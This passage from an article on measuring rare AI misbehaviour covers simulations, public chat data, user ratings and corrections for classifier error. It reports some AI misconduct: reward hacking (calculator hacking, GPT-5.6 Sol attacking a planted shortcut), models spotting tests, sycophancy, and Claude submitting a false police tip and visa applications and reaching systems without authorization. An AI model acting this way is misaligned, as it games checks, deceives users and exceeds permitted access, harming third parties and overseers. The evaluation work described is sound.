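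Traffic also changes over time. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Changes to OpenAI's standing instructions for the models complicate this comparison, but it suggests older conversations can be a poor guide to a new release. The team sampled from a long period and later concluded that using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

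Uniform sampling is also a poor way to find very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would happen about 100 times in a billion, but a sample of one million has roughly a 90% chance of containing no instance of it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the resulting bias.

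Finding an unknown kind of failure is even harder. The team audited GPT-5.4's production traffic and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The statistical argument rules out only kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 answers, and it depends on the assumption that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. The main evidence for that assumption is that the team later ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, which was fairly common in that model.

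### A public substitute for private conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot sample its production traffic, but they can use WildChat, a set of conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write new final replies in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with production rates.

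Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the team used recent private conversations. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a modest success, but the conversations were two to three years old and came from people who had volunteered to share them.

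In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five models with WildChat and found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Estimates this accurate would usually be enough to distinguish a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers from one that occurs once in 100,000, but they would often miss a doubling of the rate. The errors were much larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which few WildChat conversations involve. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

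Outside researchers also lack access to a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonesty. When Williams and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could have been due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that losing access to the reasoning mattered most when a model concealed its uncertainty.

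Their other experiment complicates the case against selected tests. They used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies by how often a grader found any problem. They then compared this ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

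A provocative test can therefore rank models correctly even when its failure rates are poor estimates of those in ordinary use. The ranking may have been easier than forecasting changes within the GPT-5 series, because it covered models from several companies and combined all kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations for the agreement. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also be less prone to serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failures such as making things up. If the second explanation is right, the agreement would be little evidence that either method measures the most serious risks.

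### Difficult prompts as stress tests

OpenAI presents simulation as a complement to difficult tests, which it considers better for severe harms that occur too rarely to appear in a sample. Suppose a dangerous request occurs once in ten million conversations and the model complies half the time. A simulation with a million conversations would probably contain no such request, but a test with 100 such requests would produce about 50 failures.

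Those 50 failures give the chance that the model complies when someone makes the request. Multiplying that chance by the frequency of the request gives a prevalence of one in 20 million. A test assembled from old failures does not measure how often users make the request. If the harm is severe enough, though, a developer may want to fix the problem without waiting to find out.

The GPT-6 Astra card includes a stress test of this kind. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards and at its highest reasoning setting, made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, while Astra made none. That figure is not an estimate of how often Sol would do this in ordinary tasks, and OpenAI does not suggest that it is. But the test revealed a tendency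 that a sample of everyday chats might never have shown.

Some stress tests may understate harm, because a model can behave better when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish traditional tests, such as coding problems and artificial scenarios, from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the material in every group of traditional tests as a test, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Challenging Prompts should be harder to recognize as a test because its prompts come from real users.

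OpenAI used both methods again for GPT-5.6 Sol, and they pointed to problems with different kinds of content. On difficult prompts, failures involving gore rose from 20.0% with GPT-5.5 to 29.2%, which would fit an increase from 13 failures to 19 on a set of 65 prompts. Using simulation, OpenAI found no significant change in gore but forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. Failures on the difficult prompts about sexual content fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.2%. OpenAI published these results when it released the model, before it could compare them with production traffic. It also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

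## Claude conversations that users chose to rate

OpenAI's testers picked difficult prompts because earlier models had failed on them. When a company studies conversations that users chose to rate, the reasons for the selection are harder to know. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the same system to grade a random sample of conversations and a sample of rated ones. On most of the measures available for both samples, potential harm or its warning signs were two or three times as common in the rated conversations.

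### A random week of conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied "disempowerment potential", which a conversation has if it could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They graded this potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to think or do.

1. They drew a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.
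2. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion.
4. Where the grade was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

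For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, endorsing a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. The table combines the researchers' counts with approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 7,200 (0.48%) |
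| Values | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 (0.53%) |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 (0.88%) |

The rates depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic.

### How far to trust the grades

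Errors by the grading models could still distort these rates. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, replying to the post *disempowerment patterns in real world ai usage*, suspected that false positives alone might exceed 1 in 1,000. The suspicion is reasonable, because Opus graded about 1,140 conversations as severe belief distortion, which is 1% of those that passed the screen. If it wrongly graded 1% of the conversations that passed as severe, those errors could produce the whole figure.

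The validation was too small to rule this out. One person graded 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the distortions and four for related conditions such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, but a moderate case graded as severe would count toward the 96%. Moderate action distortion is about 53 times as common as severe, so if Opus graded only 2% of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would account for nearly all the severe ones. This is Eddington bias again, in which errors move common cases over a threshold into a rare category. Such errors are less likely to explain the figure for severe belief distortion, since Opus would have to grade about a fifth of the moderate cases as severe to produce it.

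In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the Haiku screen also discarded 11.7% of those that Opus graded moderate or severe for at least one distortion. If it discarded the same share in the random sample, the true number of such conversations would be about 13% higher. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as high-precision estimates.

### What users choose to rate

Claude's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a response, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. The company keeps these conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues used them to look for trends. They graded 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, drawing about 42,857 from every month except the last.

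The study doesn't allow a precise comparison of the share of moderate or severe cases in the two samples. It plots monthly rates for rated conversations, but the text gives no figures beyond saying that they stayed below 10%. In the random sample, the share with at least one moderate or severe distortion lies between 0.88% and 1.88%, depending on how often the three kinds occur in the same conversation. The rate in rated conversations could therefore have been up to about 11 times as high. The samples also cover periods that do not overlap, and the researchers warn against comparing absolute rates between them.

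Four other measures give a rough idea of the difference.

| Measure | Rated conversations | Random sample, December 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed Haiku's screen | 21.6% | 7.35% | 2.9 |
| Moderate vulnerability of the user | About 4% (November 2025) | 1.8% | 2.2 |
| Mild potential for belief distortion | About 5% (November 2025) | 1.7% | 3 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | About 1% (August 2025) | 0.048% | 21 |

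The first three ratios are similar, and two of them come from adjacent months. The fourth is much larger, as we would expect from a Malmquist-like effect if users were especially likely to rate the conversations that affected them most. But timing may have raised this ratio, since the measure was near its peak in August and had partly fallen back by November. Opus's detection method may also have raised it. Opus relied on remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who say this to Claude are probably also more inclined than most to rate a conversation.

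The most common kind of distortion also differed, with belief distortion leading in the rated conversations and potential action distortion in the random sample. Ranking the kinds of distortion from the rated conversations alone would therefore give the wrong order, as happens when categories of disallowed content are ranked from OpenAI's difficult prompts.

### Did the problem grow during 2025?

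In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to the new models, partly because it continued over several months instead of happening all at once.

The rate could also have risen because the models got better at other tasks. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 400 of them because Claude failed at some basic task, and 20 of the other 600 have moderate or severe potential. The rate is 2%. If a better model avoids 300 of the basic failures and users don't rate those conversations, the same 20 cases make up 2.9% of the remaining 700.

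Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Positive ratings rose from 75.7% of all ratings in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and software development's share of the rated conversations shrank. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, has declined from one generation of models to the next. Sycophantic agreement was the most common cause of potential belief distortion, so one might have expected that distortion to decline too.

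A change in topics cannot fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the six topics where these distortions were most common. But the people who rate conversations about mental health, for example, may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, in which case the increase would be real but would not mean that the model had got worse. A random sample from late 2024 could have shown whether the rate rose in all traffic, but Anthropic no longer had those conversations.

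### Harms that users like

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all rated conversations. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. A company that looked for harm only among complaints would therefore find proportionally fewer of these conversations than if it looked at all the ratings.

High approval ratings for harmful conversations do not by themselves show that complaints under-represent these conversations relative to ordinary traffic, because that also depends on how often users rate them. Suppose 80% of all ratings are positive, compared with 90% of ratings for harmful conversations. A rated harmful conversation is then half as likely as the average rated conversation to receive a thumbs-down. But if users are three times as likely to rate harmful conversations, which is roughly the ratio for mild belief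 distortion, a harmful conversation is still 1.5 times as likely as the average conversation to end up among the complaints.

The ratings suggest that a file of complaints would miss many cases in which users adopted false beliefs. Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings. Most still held the belief, so they had no reason to complain. Users who showed signs of having acted against their own values gave ratings well below average, often because they regretted a message Claude had drafted. In the random sample, signs of adopted false beliefs were about 2.7 times as common as signs of regretted actions (0.048% against 0.018%). Complaints would make regretted actions look like a larger part of the problem than they are.

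Malmquist bias requires more severe harms to be easier to detect, but in user ratings they may be harder to detect. The grading instructions define a severe belief distortion partly by the user rarely or never pushing back, and people who do not object during a conversation seem unlikely to complain at the end of it. If so, harms found through complaints would be less severe on average than harms overall. The study cannot confirm this because it reports a single approval rate for moderate and severe cases together. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

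Anthropic later used random samples and feedback for different purposes. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations at random and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 38,000 of these asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those 38,000, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The filter makes these rates closer to an average over people than over conversations, since someone who talks to Claude every day counts no more than an occasional user.

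For its stress test, Anthropic took conversations that users had submitted through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and had newer models continue them. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. As in OpenAI's tests, this choice of conversations favours the new model. But the setup also works against the new model, because it reads the sycophantic replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic used the result to compare models and did not present it as a rate for ordinary use.

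### Weighting topics by their share of traffic

If users rate some topics more often than others, a company can partly correct for this by giving each topic its true weight. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, developed a method of this kind for estimating how satisfied users are with a language model. The simplest version is

estimated satisfaction = the sum, over all topics, of (the topic's share of all traffic × the positive share of its ratings)

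Suppose coding makes up 90% of all conversations but only 50% of rated conversations, and relationship advice makes up the rest of both. If 90% of the coding ratings and 60% of the relationship ratings are positive, the plain average is 75%. Weighting each topic by its share of all conversations gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60%, or 87%. This is inverse-probability weighting with a single response rate for each topic.

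The method assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating. If dissatisfied users with coding questions are three times as likely to leave one as satisfied users, a true satisfaction rate of 90% on that topic appears as 75%, and reweighting by topic will not reveal the error.

The ratings also cannot show how much more often dissatisfied users respond. If 100 conversations on one topic received five positive ratings and five negative ones, 50 users could have been satisfied, with a tenth of each group responding. The same ratings could also result if 80 users were satisfied and 6.25% of them responded, along with 25% of the dissatisfied users. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore tried adding rough assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so, with considerable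 variation between topics.

They tested both versions on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every response. They counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%. Then they hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some of the responses. The table shows the error of each estimate in percentage points. The ratio of dissatisfied users' rating rate to satisfied users' rating rate varied by topic, and the first column gives its maximum.

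| Maximum ratio | Plain average | Weighted by topic | Weighted, with assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

Topic weighting removed almost all of the error when its assumption was true, but left most of it when the assumption was false. The added assumptions made the estimate much better in the biased cases but worse when there was no bias. In 50 further simulations at a maximum ratio of 10 to 1, the 95% interval from the version with added assumptions always contained the true rate, while the interval from topic weighting alone never did.

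The test favoured the method, though, because the method assumed the correct average response rate for satisfied users, which an operator would have to guess. It assumed 7%, and the simulated rates ranged from 2% to 12% with an average of 7%. The default assumptions also come from services where negative ratings outnumber positive ones, whereas Claude's users left about four positive ratings for every negative one.

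Morandi and Viswanathan were estimating satisfaction, so even a perfect estimate would count a conversation that pleased a user by confirming a delusion as a success. To estimate harm, a company would have to replace the ratings with grades like those from Opus, then assume that within each topic users are no more likely to rate a harmful conversation than a harmless one. Anthropic's figures suggest that this assumption would fail for adopted false beliefs. Their rate reached about 1% in rated conversations, while in the random sample no topic had a rate of actual distortion, of any kind, above about 0.65%. Topic alone would therefore not explain the 1%, even if every rated conversation had been about the topic with the highest rate. Dividing the topics more narrowly might account for more of the gap, as might the difference in dates.

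The better estimate was also imprecise, with an interval from 38% to 72% at the 10-to-1 setting. An interval that wide may be useful for judging whether most users are satisfied, but not for measuring something that happens once in 1,300 conversations. The method also dropped 49% of the responses because they fitted no clear topic, and some rare harms may occur in unusual conversations. A company that can grade a random sample of current traffic has little need for the correction. It would be more useful for past months whose ordinary conversations are gone, if the company had kept a record of how common each topic was.

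### Models with different users

Even a complete record of each model's conversations does not make two models comparable, because different people use them. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* examined 777,453 English conversations held between April and August 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare models. OpenAI's moderation filter found harassment or hate in users' messages in 0.54% of conversations with Claude 1 and 7.21% of those with FastChat-T5, a small open model.

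Most of the difference between the models was present before they could have provoked their users. The researchers separated each user's first message, written before the model had replied, from the later ones. Across 24 models, the rate in first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%, a factor of about 36. In later messages it ranged from 0.34% to 2.26%, a factor of less than 7. Many people had pasted in the same opening prompts, but even with the duplicates removed, the models' first-message rates differed by a factor of 15.

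The records do not show which users chose their model and which were assigned one at random. Some may have written hostile openings because they knew which model they were testing, so the difference may come from how people approach a model as well as from who they are. "Hostility" also only loosely describes the messages the filter flagged. The researchers' list of hostile phrases missed many of them, and in a sample of 223 that it missed, only 8.1% were aimed at the model. Most of the others asked the model to produce toxic text.

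Requests for toxic text matter more than insults for measuring harmful output. Suppose two models each comply with 10% of such requests. If these requests make up 0.2% of one model's conversations and 7% of the other's, the models' rates of harmful output will be 0.02% and 0.7%. The second model will look 35 times worse, although both comply at the same rate.

Differences between users can reverse an apparent effect. Within conversations, the phrase list flagged 3.16% of the messages that followed an apology from the model and 1.66% of the others. But harassment was lower overall for models that apologized more often. The researchers suggest that these models were also better trained and attracted calmer users. Neither pattern shows the effect of an apology, since models often apologize when a conversation is already going badly.

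Sharma and colleagues expect different assistants to attract different users, and they published their grading instructions so that other companies could repeat the study. Even with identical instructions, a difference in results between two assistants could come from the models or from what their users asked for. Having both models reply to the same conversations, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, would remove the difference in requests for a single reply, but not for the rest of the conversation, which depends on what the users would have said next.

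## Automatic flags that miss cases or raise false alarms

A random sample of conversations avoids the problems of difficult prompts and user ratings, but someone or something still has to decide which conversations are harmful. If a classifier or language model decides, its mistakes change the measured rate.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A classifier's flag rate depends on the prevalence of harm, on its sensitivity (the share of harmful conversations that it flags) and on its specificity (the share of harmless ones that it correctly passes):

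flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a random sample of a million conversations, the classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The flag rate is therefore 1.089%, about 11 times the true prevalence.

The same classifier would give the right rate if one conversation in 11 were harmful, because the missed cases would then equal the false alarms. Its flag rate is too high at any lower prevalence and too low at any higher one. False alarms also make changes over time harder to see. If the prevalence doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flag rate would rise from 1.089% to 1.178%, an increase of only 8%.

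Solving the equation for prevalence gives a correction:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results. In the example, it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89, which is 0.1%, the true prevalence.

The correction works only if the error rates are accurate, and for rare harms the specificity has to be extremely accurate. If the true specificity is 99% but the investigator uses 99.1%, the estimated prevalence more than doubles, from 0.1% to 0.21%. If the investigator uses 98.9%, the estimate falls below zero. An error in sensitivity matters much less here, since using 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only to 0.113%.

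To keep specificity's contribution to the uncertainty in the prevalence down to 20%, people would have to check the classifier on about 310,000 harmless conversations. They could get the same precision without the classifier by reading about 25,000 random conversations.

Having people review the flags usually takes less work. In the example, they would confirm 900 of the 10,890 flags, and dividing 900 by the 90% sensitivity gives the true total of 1,000. This method needs no estimate of specificity, but it does need the sensitivity, which nobody can learn from the flags alone.

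### An ordering agent that passed every test

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared automatic checks with human review for an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The main problem was the checks' low sensitivity. Their company runs the agent for South-East Asian brands, and they tested the version used for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions, including ones about allergies, and places the order once the customer confirms.

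The conversations, each with five to nine customer messages, came from a program that generated test customers. A language model judged every conversation on whether the agent had understood the request, kept to the brand's tone, and personalized the service. The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate pass-or-fail check, the "gate", decided whether the conversation counted as a failure. Human reviewers then read the full conversations and the agent's actions, such as changes to the cart.

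In the first batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic system had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Typically, the agent treated items as being in the cart when they were not, placed orders without a clear confirmation, or refused to place them after a clear confirmation.

In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote bug notes on 125, and 114 of these described faults in the confirmation step or the cart. Its scoring form had no category for such faults, so it filed 113 of the 114 under the brand's tone. The gate did not use the scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate reported 121 failures, but in every one the agent had not responded.

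The Rogan-Gladen formula cannot recover the 23 defects from a flag rate of zero, because its numerator becomes specificity minus one, which is at most zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing gives no information about the true rate without independent human data.

The problem is the gate's low sensitivity more than the zero count. If human review had shown that a gate catches 20% of defective conversations, zero flags in 100 random conversations would put the true defect rate below about 15%, at the 95% confidence level. This gate had almost no chance of flagging the defects that the reviewers found, so its lack of flags was no more informative than a telescope's failure to detect objects too faint for it.

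Zhang and colleagues also corrected a hypothetical flag rate of 10% for missed cases and false alarms. They assumed a specificity between 95% and 100% and used a sensitivity of 18% to 22% based on their reviews. The corrected rate was between 29% and 56%, roughly three to six times the flag rate.

That range is only a rough guide. Nobody had measured the specificity, and if it were 90%, false alarms alone would produce a flag rate of 10% and the corrected rate would be zero. The sensitivity figure was the share of recurring problems that the system caught, but the formula requires the share of defective conversations it caught. The test program also favoured complicated orders, which the gate handles worst, so Zhang and colleagues expect the undercount to be smaller with real customers.

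### False alarms in police records

A study of British police records found errors mostly in the other direction. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) had a small language model search 2,977 incident logs from one police force for signs of four problems. The model read longer logs in segments and labelled each segment five times. Relins and Birks combined the answers into "no evidence", "uncertain" or "strong evidence".

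They then reviewed 250 of the 3,850 segments by hand, including some that the model had not flagged, and used the results to correct the rates.

| Problem | Logs with any evidence, according to the model | After correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
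| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The model often treated a single instance of drug use as substance misuse, or confused alcohol with drugs. It also treated hotel or hospital stays as signs of homelessness.

Relins and Birks measured how often each of the model's labels was right, so they did not use the Rogan-Gladen formula, which starts from how often the classifier flags a real case. They drew 250 segments at random from the reviewed ones, allowing repeats, and calculated how often the reviewers had changed each label to each of the others. They then changed the labels of all 3,850 segments with the same frequencies, combined the segments into incidents and recorded the rates. They did this 10,000 times, took the median as the estimate and used the spread for the interval.

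This method also corrects for missed cases if the reviewers check enough unflagged segments. They checked 131 that the model had labelled as showing no evidence of mental ill health and found evidence in five. Because more than two-thirds of all logs had that label, even a 3.8% miss rate implies roughly 80 missed incidents.

However, the 131 were not a random sample of unflagged segments. Only 40 came from the group with no sign of any of the four problems. The other 91 were reviewed because the model had found signs of a different problem. If people with one problem often have others, the model may miss fewer cases in ordinary logs than this figure suggests.

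### Errors that depend on the text

The Rogan-Gladen formula also assumes that the classifier has the same error rate in every group being compared. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested this assumption on 1.25 million comments on news articles, already labelled by human raters. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that did not contain the word "you", and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. A single human rater wrongly flagged 6% of the first group and 10% of the second.

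People say "you" more often in replies deep in a discussion because they are answering each other. The human labels show toxicity falling by 0.12 percentage points with each further level of reply, while Haiku's labels show it rising by 0.93 points.

The standard correction raised the false increase to 2.02 points. It subtracts the same number of false alarms at every depth, which leaves the difference between depths unchanged, and then divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. Here the divisor was about 0.46, so the correction more than doubled the false increase.

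Haiku did not show this bias in a set of conversations between people and chatbots. But a similar error could distort a comparison between two AI models. Suppose both have a prevalence of 0.1%, and the classifier's sensitivity is 90% for both. If its specificity is 99% on one model's replies but 98.5% on the other's, perhaps because the second model writes more bluntly, the second model's flag rate will be 46% higher.

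### Sensitivity at each level of severity

In the earlier example of a million conversations, the system flagged 5% of mild harms, 40% of moderate ones and 90% of severe ones. Human review removed the false alarms and left 99 confirmed cases out of 1,110 harmful conversations, an average sensitivity of 8.9%. An operator who did not know the sensitivity might estimate it from a set of harmful test conversations, then divide 99 by that estimate to get the total number of harmful conversations. That total would depend heavily on which conversations were in the test set.

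| Test conversations | Measured sensitivity | Estimated number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Severe only | 90% | 110 |
| Equal numbers of mild, moderate and severe | 45% | 220 |
| The same mix as in real use | 8.9% | 1,110 |
| Mild only | 5% | 1,980 |

The first mistake is easy to make because developers have good reason to test their classifiers on the most dangerous material. The classifier catches 90% of severe harms, but using that figure for all harms makes the estimated total about 10 times too low.

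Even the correct average sensitivity becomes wrong when the mix of severities changes. Suppose a new model produces 500 mild harms, 100 moderate ones and 40 severe ones. The system catches 25, 40 and 36 of these, or 101 in all. Dividing by the old average of 8.9% gives about 1,130 harms, almost the same as before. But the total has fallen from 1,110 to 640, while the number of severe harms has quadrupled. An operator who knew the sensitivity at each severity level could detect both changes.

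The police logs contain evidence that detection can vary in this way. Control-room staff had attached markers for three of the four problems to some incidents. Relins and Birks compared these markers with the model's uncorrected labels. The table gives the share of incidents that had a marker.

| Evidence in the log, according to the model | Mental ill health | Substance misuse | Alcohol dependence |
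|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 39% | 8% | 6% |
| Uncertain | 19% | 5% | 16% |
| None | 6% | 0.4% | 1% |

For mental ill health, staff were about twice as likely to mark an incident with strong evidence as one with uncertain evidence. A study of marked incidents would therefore include too many clear cases, much as a flux-limited survey includes too many luminous stars. For alcohol, staff were more likely to mark incidents with uncertain evidence, although only 36 incidents had strong evidence. Strength of evidence also differs from severity, since a minor problem can be described very clearly in a log. Relins and Birks found that many of the markers matched nothing in the text, and suspected that staff applied them inconsistently.

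Errors in judging severity also distort the estimated total when each severity level has its own weight. A mild case that the system caught should count as 20 cases, and a severe one as 1.1. If a reviewer mistakes one severe case for a mild one, the estimated total rises by about 19. Eddington bias can also inflate the count of severe cases.

### Reviewing conversations that nobody flagged

To find out what a classifier misses, people have to read conversations it did not flag. In the example of a million conversations, the classifier left 999,500 unflagged, of which 1,011 were harmful. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain about 10 harmful ones, so the estimated number of missed harmful conversations would be uncertain by about 31%.

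The classifier's scores can make the review more efficient. Suppose that 50,000 of the unflagged conversations had scores just below the threshold, and that 800 of the missed harms were among them. The other 949,500 had low scores and contained the remaining 211. The operator could sample the two groups separately:

1. Reviewers read 5,000 random conversations from the higher-scoring group and find about 80 harms. Each stands for 10, giving 800.
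2. They read 5,000 from the lower-scoring group and find about one. Each harm found there stands for 190, so the estimate is right on average but imprecise.
3. They add the two estimates to get the number of missed harms, for each level of severity as well as in total.
4. For each level, they divide the number of harms that the system caught by the number caught plus the number missed.

This reduces the uncertainty from about 31% to 22% with the same amount of reading. If the review gives an estimate of 950 missed mild harms, for example, the sensitivity for mild harms is 50 / (50 + 950), or 5%.

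Reading only the higher-scoring group, where almost all the discoveries are, would miss a fifth of the unflagged harms in the example, including any that the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, avoids this by giving every comment a known chance of selection. It uses the classifier's scores to favour the comments for which human labels will be most informative, then corrects for the unequal chances. Estimates of trends like the one in toxicity are then unbiased, whatever mistakes the classifier makes. In simulations, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false increase.

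That number would not be enough for most harmful AI behaviour, which is rarer than the toxic comments in Yue and Vance's data (7.6% of the total). Zhang and colleagues suggest about 200 human labels to measure the accuracy of their ordering agent's judge. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones.

Sensitivity is even harder to estimate for severe harms. In the example, the system caught nine and missed one, which the reviewers would probably not find. If they found no severe harms in their sample of 5,000 low-scoring conversations, the whole low-scoring group could still contain up to 570, at the 95% confidence level. The sensitivity for severe harms could therefore be anywhere from less than 2% to 100%. An operator would have to narrow this range with planted test conversations, like the simulated signals that physicists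 add to gravitational-wave data, and should report the result separately from the sensitivity for milder harms.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly judged one in 1,000 harmless conversations to be harmful, they would double the estimated number of missed harms. Checking everything they mark as harmful a second time would take little work, because in this review it would cover only about 90 conversations. In the third batch of tests on the ordering agent, a verifier told to refute each finding confirmed only 85 of 147 suspected defects.

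A second check of this kind does not find cases that the first reviewer missed. When two people independently labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed about eight, and in seven of these one person had missed a real defect. Some of the sample therefore needs two independent readers, whatever the first one decides.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

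Some harmful actions are discovered only when a company searches its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites and computer systems, including running commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms and reaching restricted data.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam; nobody had forwarded it to them.

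*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a Claude model also submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered the incidents involving government systems in late September, so the May application had gone unnoticed for about four months.

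Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact. The circumstances that limited the harm also made the events hard to notice. The spam label kept the false tip away from detectives, who might have wasted time on it but might also have complained. A record based on outside complaints would therefore leave out tips that caused no trouble, so it would undercount false tips and overstate their average harm.

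Anthropic's own searches can also miss cases. Its September report describes four earlier, more serious incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three of the incidents. It later realized that the scan had left out some transcripts with internet access, and found the fourth among those.

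Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of transcripts does not give a useful rate. The result was one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first scan but one per 120 million in the wider search, because most of the added material came from other kinds of work. The right denominator for the risk in cybersecurity tests is the number of test runs in which Claude could reach the internet, and for the false tip it would be the number of runs in which Claude could have submitted a real form.

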